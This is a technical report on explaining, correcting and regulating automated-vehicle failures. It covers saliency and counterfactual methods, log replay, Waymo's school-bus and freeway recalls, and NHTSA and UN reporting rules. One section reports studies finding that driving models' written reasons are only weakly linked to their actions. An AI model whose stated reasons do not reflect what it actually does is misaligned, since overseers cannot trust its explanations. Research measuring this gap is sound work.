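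A method that fails these checks can't explain what the network learned, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the trained weights. The map may still highlight pixels that had little effect on the decision, or leave out ones that mattered. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) includes examples in which a driving model's map gives too little weight to important cues in situations such as looking both ways before a right turn. Engineers can't tell from the map alone whether the driving network ignored the cue or the map failed to show that the network used it.

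If a saliency map highlights a bus's flashing lights, investigators can learn more by covering the lights in the image with a grey patch and checking whether the network's output changes. But a grey patch on a bus is itself an unfamiliar input, so the output may change because of the patch rather than the missing lights.

### The smallest change that avoids a failure

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to behave safely. Engineers can search for the smallest such difference:

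minimise d(x, x′) subject to ρ(F(x′)) ≥ 0

Here x is the recorded scenario, x′ is a changed version, and d measures the size of the change. F(x′) is what the system would do in x′, and ρ is the margin by which that behavior would satisfy the safety rule.

If the van cuts in 20 m ahead but the closing speed is 12 m/s, the car hits it, because braking at 6 m/s² after a one-second delay requires a gap of 24 m. Engineers can compare changes in metres with changes in seconds by dividing each change by how much that quantity typically varies. The typical variations here are invented.

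| What changes | Limit for avoiding the crash | Size of change | Typical variation | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 24 m | 4 m | 5 m | 0.8 |
| Closing speed | 10.6 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.7 |
| Reaction delay | 0.67 s | 0.33 s | 0.2 s | 1.7 |
| Braking | 9 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 3.0 |

Increasing the gap by 1.7 m and reducing the closing speed by 0.8 m/s is a change with a relative size of only about 0.5. This is close to the best solution if only the gap and the speed may change, but it requires the van to have been slightly farther away and slightly faster, which no developer can arrange. If the engineers instead hold the van's behaviour and the car's braking fixed, the car has to react a third of a second sooner, which leads them to examine how early the perception software recognises the lane change. The explanation therefore depends heavily on what the engineers allow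 to vary.

In camera images, the smallest change may be a pattern of pixels that no person would notice. Such a change would show that the network is fragile but would not identify a situation on the road. Engineers can restrict the search to realistic changes, such as different weather or a missing vehicle.

The search can also cover the car's possible responses instead of changes to the scene. *RefineDrive* (2026) compares a failed trajectory with stored ones, testing them from nearest to farthest and stopping at the first that is safe in the current scene. The result shows what the car should have done, but not why it did something else.

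Finding what reproduces a failure differs from finding what prevents it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that crashes while steering around numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who found only the first group might expect removing obstacle 3 to prevent the crash, but the second group would still cause it. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 prevents the crash, even though those two alone don't cause it.

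A group that reproduces the failure helps engineers build more tests, and a group whose removal prevents the failure helps them plan a repair. Engineers can find both kinds of group without access to the neural controller's internals, as long as they can rerun the scene in a simulator.

### Replaying the log with corrected perception

Many automated cars divide the work among modules. Perception lists the objects, prediction estimates how they will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. If the recording includes what passed between the modules, engineers can correct one module's output and leave the others alone. For the school bus, they would proceed like this:

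1. They replay the recording with the original software and confirm that it again plans to pass the bus.
2. They correct the object list by hand, changing the truck to a school bus with its signals on.
3. They run the original prediction and planning software on the corrected list.

If the software now plans to stop, the misclassification was necessary for this failure. If it still plans to pass, the software has another fault, perhaps a planner that stops only for buses in its own lane. The failure may disappear only when the engineers correct both faults.

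Engineers can also vary when the correct label appears in the replay. At 15 m/s, with a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 45 m to stop. If the label becomes correct when the bus is 60 m away, the car can stop gently. If it becomes correct at 30 m, the car has to brake at 5 m/s². Engineers can therefore use the replay to turn the cause into a requirement that the software recognise a stopped school bus from at least 45 m away at this speed.

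A successful replay doesn't show that a retrained network would produce the same labels, because a person corrected the list with hindsight. As in shadow mode, the recording also can't show what would have happened after the new plan departed from it, so engineers have to continue in a simulator.

*ROCAS* (2024) uses a broader search that changes both the physical scene and the software's settings to identify the outside object that triggered an accident and the setting that let it happen.

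Grewal and colleagues describe end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, as existing alongside modular systems. Replay is harder with these networks because there may be no object list to correct. Engineers can edit the image, but this affects every later calculation and doesn't locate the fault. They can also edit the network's internal values, but nobody has labelled those numbers, and the network may use one number to recognise buses, judge distance and choose a steering angle. Developers can train the network to output an object list as well as driving commands, but correcting the list has no effect if the steering doesn't depend on it.

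Sometimes engineers have only a recording and a short report from the field. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with driverless mining trucks made by Volvo Autonomous Solutions. The reported time of a fault can be several minutes late, and the reporter's theory of the cause can be wrong. In the paper's system, several language-model agents analyse the same evidence separately, with methods such as fault trees, and only one agent sees the reporter's theory. The system ranks a cause higher when several agents reach it independently.

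On 12 past incidents with known fixes, the system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in ten cases, compared with eight for a single agent with the same model and tools. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. In one case, the single agent followed a misleading theory from the report. But in another, only the agent that examined the reporter's theory produced a fully correct hypothesis, so hiding such theories altogether would lose information.

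The quality of the explanations was harder to judge. One expert accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine cases, and the other did so in only four. In three cases the system found the right file but neither expert accepted its explanation. The timelines were more dependable. In eight cases, both experts judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. A timeline is also useful to an investigator because others can check each entry against the recording.

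### Reasons stated in words

Some driving and robot models write a reason before they act, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". The text seems to serve as the missing module, since engineers can read and replace it. If the text determines the action, replacing the reason should change the action.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tried this on four driving models. They kept the camera images the same and edited each model's own reasoning. For example, they replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. They also deleted the text, filled it with meaningless characters or inserted a decision from another scene. Because any change of wording may shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

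Δ = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrased path, original path)

Suppose a contradictory reason moves the path by 0.5 m on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 m. Then only 0.1 m of the 0.5 m is due to the change in meaning.

In all four models, changing the meaning of the stated reasons had a small effect compared with blanking the camera images. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so a small share of that effect could still matter. The difference between stopping and continuing would be a more useful comparison. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 12.5 m, while a car that continues covers 50 m in five seconds. If the text fully controlled the action, reversing a decision to stop should move the end of the path by tens of metres.

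The researchers also used an image editor to replace the object a model had named as its reason with a realistic background, then had the model generate new reasoning and a new path. This tests whether the reason depends on the scene. Editing the text instead tests whether the action depends on the reason, and a model can pass either test while failing the other.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects affect a car's decision. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian on the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more accurately did not reliably plan better paths when a question changed the scene. But with 13 models, a correlation has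 to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

In one robot policy, by contrast, the stated reasoning clearly affected the action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the policy a corrupted instruction, which reduced its success rate. When the bad instruction was kept but the reasoning was replaced with the reasoning for the correct instruction, the policy recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Whether stated reasons matter therefore differs between models, and developers have to measure it for each one. A strong effect is also a risk, because an error in the text becomes an error in the movement.

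*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's reasoning affects its actions by cutting the reasoning short. If the robot chooses the same action after two steps of reasoning as after all of them, the remaining steps probably made no difference. The measured dependence on reasoning was notably low when the robot had to act with no reasoning at all. The paper attributes this to the underlying model, OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing reasons first.

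*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out that text can improve performance without being faithful, since writing anything might give a network more computation before it acts. The researchers trained a separate model to score whether each reason fits the scene and follows from the previous step, then used the score as a reward in further training. The resulting policy responded 1.6 times as well to rare changed scenarios as a leading policy. But a reason can meet both criteria without having caused the action, so this score can't replace the intervention tests.

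### Self-explaining systems and warranted reliance

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), a general design for machines that explain themselves during operation. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, and analyses the data for anything that needs explaining, such as a question from the user or an unusual manoeuvre. It then builds an explanation from a model that links events to causes, and presents it in a form that suits the recipient.

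In one example, a driver has to wait at roadworks although the road ahead looks clear. The system explains that a car is coming through the narrow section and that an emergency vehicle has priority. An engineer could receive the same explanation with more technical detail.

These explanations can be faithful if they come from the same rules that control the machine. But engineers have to write the model of causes, and it covers only behaviour they anticipated. The system can't explain new behaviour until experts or a learning program have extended the model, so explanations are least available in unknown unsafe scenarios. The proposal contains worked examples but no experiment, though Blumreiter and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar explanations improved operators' understanding of autonomous underwater vehicles.

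If a software update changes the explanation for a system's behaviour, that can be a warning even if the behaviour looks the same. Suppose the old version stopped for a school bus because of its flashing lights and the new one stops because of its yellow paint. Both pass every test with yellow buses, but the new version may stop for parked yellow trucks and miss a bus covered in snow. Engineers can look for such changes by running both versions on the same recordings.

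The comparison needs a baseline, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values can drive equally well but produce different attention maps. Engineers could train several copies of the old version, measure how much their explanations usually differ, and investigate only changes larger than that. They then have to test the suspicion, here by showing the new version yellow trucks and snow-covered buses. An unchanged explanation is weaker evidence that the network still works the same way, especially if the explanation was never faithful.

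Users and remote assistants have to decide when to rely on the machine. Their reliance is warranted if they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, so an experiment has to include wrong outputs. Suppose a remote assistant sees 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
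| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 78 | 90 |

In this invented example, explanations improve the total but also increase the number of dangerous mistakes by half. A study that reported only the total, or only how much people trusted the system, would not show that increase.

Experiments have found a similar risk. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and other researchers gave people an AI's recommendations on text classification and law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same year, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues found that over-reliance fell when people had to think before accepting advice, for example by making their own decision first. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A remote assistant with seconds to answer may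 not have time for this extra thinking.

Drivers also react to the content of a message. In a 2015 simulator study, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested a car that announced its automatic braking in advance. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred that message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. The study shows that a correct reason can help a driver prepare, but not how drivers respond to a convincing reason that is wrong.

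### Whether a safety case needs explanations

Some engineers think a system's safety can't be assured unless its behavior can be explained. Testing covers only a sample of scenarios, so a safety case also needs reasons to believe that the system will behave well in the rest. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, hold that the arguments required for safety-critical systems are hard to make for opaque models.

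Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that people need to understand models but opposes adding explanations to opaque ones. She argued in 2019 that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and users don't know which. Rudin therefore recommends building models that people can understand directly, which she says often perform just as well.

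Scaramuzza and Tamburri's field study covers an underwater robot that buries power cables. Sudden loads on the robot's cable guide can force a costly second pass. The researchers asked four experts for theories about the cause, such as steering movements that scrape the guide along the trench, and turned these theories into inputs for a small model. They then checked whether each input's weight kept the expected sign from cable to cable. The model predicted load peaks up to three minutes ahead, with a score of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Including the experts' knowledge halved its false alarms.

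Even a stable weight doesn't prove that steering causes the loads, since operators may steer more in difficult soil. The weights can be interpreted because the model's inputs are named physical quantities, such as speed and pressure, whereas a weight for each pixel of a camera image would explain nothing. Requiring interpretable models is therefore realistic for the robot's cable guide, an insulin pump, or a car's planner or fallback controller, but much harder for the car's perception.

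Others regard behavioural evidence as sufficient. Pedestrians need the car to stop, and a developer can measure whether it does without knowing how the network works. Behavioural evidence also can't persuade people merely by sounding reasonable, as an explanation can. But the fleet estimates showed that it is weakest for rare deaths, new cities and new software versions, where an explanation would be most valuable.

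The value of explanations as safety evidence depends on whether they help people predict failures they haven't yet seen. A developer could test this by giving one group of engineers explanations for 50 known failures of a self-driving car and another group only the recordings. Both groups would predict which of 200 new scenarios the car will fail, and the developer would then run them all. If the explanations improved the predictions, they would be evidence that the developer understands the system beyond its tests. If they didn't, the engineers could still use them to choose what to investigate, but the safety case would have to rest on the results of replays and other interventions.

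## Correcting a discovered failure and checking the correction

After a replay locates a fault, the developer has to choose a fix and then check whether the fleet behaves better. In the invented example from earlier sections, perception software mistakes a stopped school bus for a truck. Engineers could retrain the network, add a rule, change the map, or keep the cars away from school buses, but any of these can cause new problems.

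### What a correction can break

Retraining addresses the mistake at its source and may also help the network recognize buses that nobody recorded. But it changes the weights the network uses for every other object. If engineers add thousands of school-bus clips to the training data, the network may start to mistake other large vehicles for school buses. Suppose the cars meet 1,000 other large vehicles for every stopped school bus. If that mistake became 0.01 percentage points more common, the cars would make 1,000 needless stops for every 10,000 stopped school buses they met, while preventing perhaps 20 violations.

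Adding a rule does not change the network. For example, engineers might require the car to wait for any large vehicle with flashing red lights. They can read this rule and test it separately, although the car still has to detect the lights. The rule can also conflict with existing ones. A car waiting for a school bus may block a fire engine, but making way for the fire engine may mean passing the bus. Engineers then have to rank the rules or write exceptions, and an exception can apply at the wrong moment.

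With a map constraint, the car avoids certain streets whatever its cameras detect. A developer that has the school district's timetable could keep the car off streets with bus stops for an hour each morning. This takes much less time than retraining, but it doesn't help with a bus that runs late or changes its route.

Narrowing the operational design domain goes further. For instance, suspending all driverless service while school buses are running prevents the cars from passing them. But passengers will travel some other way, possibly with drivers who also pass school buses. The developer also loses the encounters with school buses that it needs to show its next version handles them properly.

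### Tests and release

Engineers first run the new version on the recording on which the old one failed, and on variants of it with different lighting, distances and directions of approach. They should keep some variants out of the training data, because a retrained network may do well on the clips it was trained on and still fail on other buses.

Regression tests check that the rest of the system still works after a fix. Engineers run the old and new versions on an archive of scenarios and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version passes 49,500 of 50,000 scenarios. The new one passes 180 that the old one failed, and fails 30 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises from 99.0% to 99.3%, but someone has to review the 30 new failures, since one failure to stop for a pedestrian could outweigh all the improvements. Some of the 30 may be due to chance, because simulations with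 random elements can end differently each time. Engineers can run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance.

If the new version passes, the developer can install it on a few cars before the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that each car in a fleet of 3,000 meets one stopped school bus a week and commits a violation in 0.2% of encounters. If 300 cars get the update, they meet 300 buses in the first week. Even if the update changed nothing, there would be a 55% chance of no violations that week, so this stage can't show that the correction works. But it can reveal a serious new fault, because if the update raised the violation rate to 2%, the chance of a week without violations would be only 0.2%.

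A slow rollout leaves the known fault in the other 2,700 cars, and undoing a bad update brings the fault back. The developer of an urgent correction therefore needs a restriction it can impose if the update goes wrong, such as a ban on driving at school times.

The developer also has to revise the safety case, because the failure showed that a claim, such as "the car remains stopped for school buses", was false although the evidence seemed to support it. Engineers need to find out what was wrong with the evidence and which other claims depend on the same kind of test. If every test took place in daylight, for example, their claims about ambulances may have the same weakness. The revised claim needs evidence from the new version and a safety performance indicator that would reveal the fault if it came back.

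### Waymo's school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that it had approached from a side street. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. A media report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

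According to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the company's own monitoring had also found an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued too early. This may be a different event from the one in Atlanta, because the filing doesn't name the city and the Atlanta car stopped completely at first.

School districts provided much of the other evidence. Austin's school district listed 19 violations in a November 2025 letter. By January, Austin's count had risen to 23, and Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Both districts reported violations to the police, who issued citations to Waymo. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

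In Waymo's account, unlike in the invented example, the cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus. They had long had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With this version, a car waiting at a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to make room.

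An update had turned an existing feature into a hazard. Correcting the object list in a replay would probably not have helped, because the fault was in the software's prediction. To catch it before release, a regression test would have had to continue after the car stopped, until the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why its tests missed the change. The update also can't explain any of Atlanta's violations that happened before the August release.

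Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. After validating the correction, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized making way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. It also contained other improvements for school buses, so it is harder to tell what effect each change had.

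Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even after fixing it, as NBC Washington reported in *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, about an earlier recall.

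### Violations after the remedy

Austin officials counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district complained in a letter quoted by Government Technology that the updates clearly weren't working as intended. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children board and leave buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo's recall filing lists only the software change as a remedy.

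The best-documented later violation happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

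If the wrong answer made the car move, the November correction couldn't have prevented this violation. The safety case therefore also needs a claim about how accurately the assistants answer. Suppose cars ask for help in 1,000 of every 10,000 encounters, and assistants wrongly tell them to continue in 1% of those requests. The wrong answers would cause ten violations, however good the software is. Engineers could stop a "No" from overriding the car's own detection of flashing lights, but then a car that wrongly detected flashing lights would stay stopped.

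The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall hadn't fully solved the problem, and expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the new software. It has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the opening document. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March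 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The causes of the later incidents are unknown. The remedy may not have fixed the original fault in every situation, another fault may cause the same behaviour, or remote assistants may have given more wrong answers. NHTSA intends to identify the causes, and opening the query doesn't mean it has found the remedy inadequate. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause of the January violation, including why the remote assistant answered "No".

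### How many encounters a check needs

Developers can use the rule of three to calculate how much driving they need to check a correction. Suppose that before an invented correction, a fleet committed 20 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, a rate of 0.2%. After about 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 encounters without a violation, the developer can reject an unchanged rate with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, it has to rule out rates above 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 encounters. Violations during the check increase the numbers:

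| Violations during the check | Encounters needed to reject an unchanged rate | Encounters needed to support a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 31,000 |

The developer has to choose a row in advance. If it plans for 1,500 encounters, sees a violation and then extends the test to 2,400, a useless correction has two chances to pass and will pass more than 5% of the time.

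A good correction can easily fail the stricter test. If it cuts the violation rate exactly tenfold, 15,000 encounters will contain three violations on average, and the chance of none is only 5%. The correction would have to cut the rate more than a hundredfold to have an 80% chance of passing without a violation.

The old rate is uncertain too. With 20 recorded violations, the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 31 per 10,000. If it was 12, the developer would need about 2,500 encounters to reject an unchanged rate. Developers also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably look better even without a correction.

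The check has to measure violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, because most miles involve no school bus. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week in term time but only 100 in July. If it commits a violation in 0.2% of encounters all year, it commits three violations per million miles in term time and 0.1 in July. The rate per mile falls 30-fold because of the school calendar, even though the software is no safer. Adding freeway trips would also lower the rate per mile.

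Some encounters with buses are harder than others. When a bus stands still for longer, a car with Waymo's original fault has more time to drive on too early. Engineers should therefore compare similar encounters before and after the correction. They also need to count buses without relying on the car's own perception, for example by using the cameras on the buses.

Both sides' statements in the Waymo case are hard to interpret without these numbers. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. NHTSA opened its query almost a year later, after roughly 36 more weeks of school. If the fleet met the same number of buses in each school week and the agency's count covered the whole period, 80% of the incidents would have come after the remedy even if the remedy had no effect. If it had cut the rate by two thirds, the share would still be 57%. Finding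 that most incidents came after the remedy therefore shows that the problem continued, but not whether it became less common.

Waymo's statement has a similar gap. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week, according to Education Week, so several months could provide strong evidence. But Waymo counts citations, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. Suppose the cars had 10,000 encounters after March in places where violations can lead to citations. If every violation led to a citation, the upper bound would be three violations per 10,000 encounters. If only one in five did, the bound would be 15 per 10,000, not far below the rate of 20 in the invented example. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of encounters and all the violations it knows of, including those that weren't cited.

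### Restricting the cars first

In 2026, Waymo responded to several other failures by restricting where its cars could drive before it had a final remedy. The dates and numbers in the table come from the recall filings, except in the last column, which relies on press reports about the filing and the restrictions.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
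|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall filed | 10 December 2025 | 6 May 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Driving systems or vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Events described | 12 citations | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Restriction | None listed | From 20 April | After the April events, and again from 19 May | From November |
| Final remedy on all cars | 17 November 2025 | In development at filing | 29 June 2026 | In development on 20 November |

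The flood recall began on 20 April with an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed down. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA still required an amended report because Waymo hadn't supplied a final remedy, according to the agency's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

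A restriction like this works only if someone can predict where the danger will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restriction may not have covered those streets, since it applied only to faster roads.

The freeway failures show how a correction can be too narrow. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area instead entered construction zones by driving between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this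 to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The school-bus fault also came from giving one goal too much priority, so regression tests should include situations where the car's goals conflict.

Waymo first filed this recall with NHTSA on 17 June, describing the remedy only in general terms and promising an update once the remedy was in use. In an amended filing on 2 July, Waymo reported that it had begun installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and updated every driverless car by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one.

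By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the November filing by the car news site AutoSpies, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide and was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

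These incidents show that the June remedy didn't cover every case. As with the school buses, they don't show whether it reduced the failure rate, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the remedy.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day. In May, one of its cars had stopped for an officer directing traffic. When other vehicles blocked its view of the officer, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle. This failure is much harder to avoid by restricting where the cars drive, because an officer can appear at any junction. Waymo corrected the fault with a software update that it completed on 6 November.

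A restriction is easier to justify on freeways because cars can usually take another road, although ordinary streets have more pedestrians and junctions. California will lift its ban once Waymo has shown that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. CBS News reports that Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can protect road workers while the company collects new encounters, but if they take over well before the cones, the company can't see what the car would have done, as in shadow mode.

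## Reporting duties and outside oversight

In-service monitoring and reporting is a manufacturer's legal duty to observe its deployed systems and report specified events to an authority. Through these reports, the authority learns only about events that the law specifies and the manufacturer notices. For example, the US crash-reporting order required Waymo to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but it didn't cover a Waymo car's school-bus violation in Atlanta because the car hit nothing. The federal investigation into that violation began with a media report.

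### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and last amended it in April 2025. The order requires only the companies it names to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. It named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A crash qualifies if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this 30-second window, companies would not have to report a crash if the system handed control back just before impact.

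| What happened | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above occurred | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the car struck something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
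| A near miss or traffic violation without an impact | No report | No report |

A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking makes another driver hit a wall. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives any information about the crash, even an unverified complaint or news story. NHTSA accepts unverified reports because it wants them while the evidence is fresh. If important details change, the company must send an update the following month.

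Each report describes the crash, the damage and the car's movement beforehand, and records whether the car was inside its operational design domain. NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. It can then demand more data, and an investigation may lead to a recall. As of May 2026, the agency planned to make the order a permanent regulation but had not proposed one.

### Violations without a crash

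NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting in May 2026, when it sought approval to extend the order for three years. It said that reports of near misses, or of dangers the automation avoided, would increase the burden on companies, and that it prefers to concentrate on the kinds of incident that have most informed its investigations. It also pointed out that it reads complaints and media reports, and that manufacturers must report any safety defect whether or not it has caused a crash.

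The school-bus case gives this position some support, because NHTSA opened its investigation without needing a crash report. But school buses are unusually well watched, and the school districts in Atlanta and Austin kept their own counts of violations. If a car drives past a road worker's stop sign at night, there may be no witness who knows where to complain.

The argument about useful reports is also partly circular. The order has never required near-miss reports, so they could not have informed NHTSA's investigations as much as crash reports have.

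How much the burden would grow depends on what companies had to report. In the invented fleet from earlier sections, 3,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus a week and commit a violation in 0.2% of encounters, which makes six violations a week, or 216 in a 36-week school year. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours, so reporting every violation would take 432 hours a year, about 2% of the time that all companies together now spend on the order. If the fleet's operator instead had to report every hard braking, and each car braked hard once a day, it would file more than a million reports a year. The burden is therefore a strong objection to a broad definition of a near miss, but not to a short list of serious violations.

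A violation is also easier to define than a near miss. Companies and regulators can argue about how close a near miss has to be, but a police citation for passing a school bus is a definite event to report. In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, 89% of respondents wanted companies to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. The survey didn't establish how close a near miss must be to count as such an incident.

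### The UN regulations

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on 24 June 2026, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The Forum approved Regulation No. 185 at the same session. The two regulations have largely the same technical requirements but differ in legal force.

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such a regulation binds the members that apply it, and that they recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No. 185 can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. Under United Nations rules, a member can opt out by objecting or by giving notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some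 light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It places no duties on manufacturers until a country writes them into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says members are expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text, or explain in writing why they can't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has already described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

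A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Reports therefore have a bigger role than under the US order. Before release, an authority reviews the claim that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After release, the reports help the authority judge whether that claim still holds.

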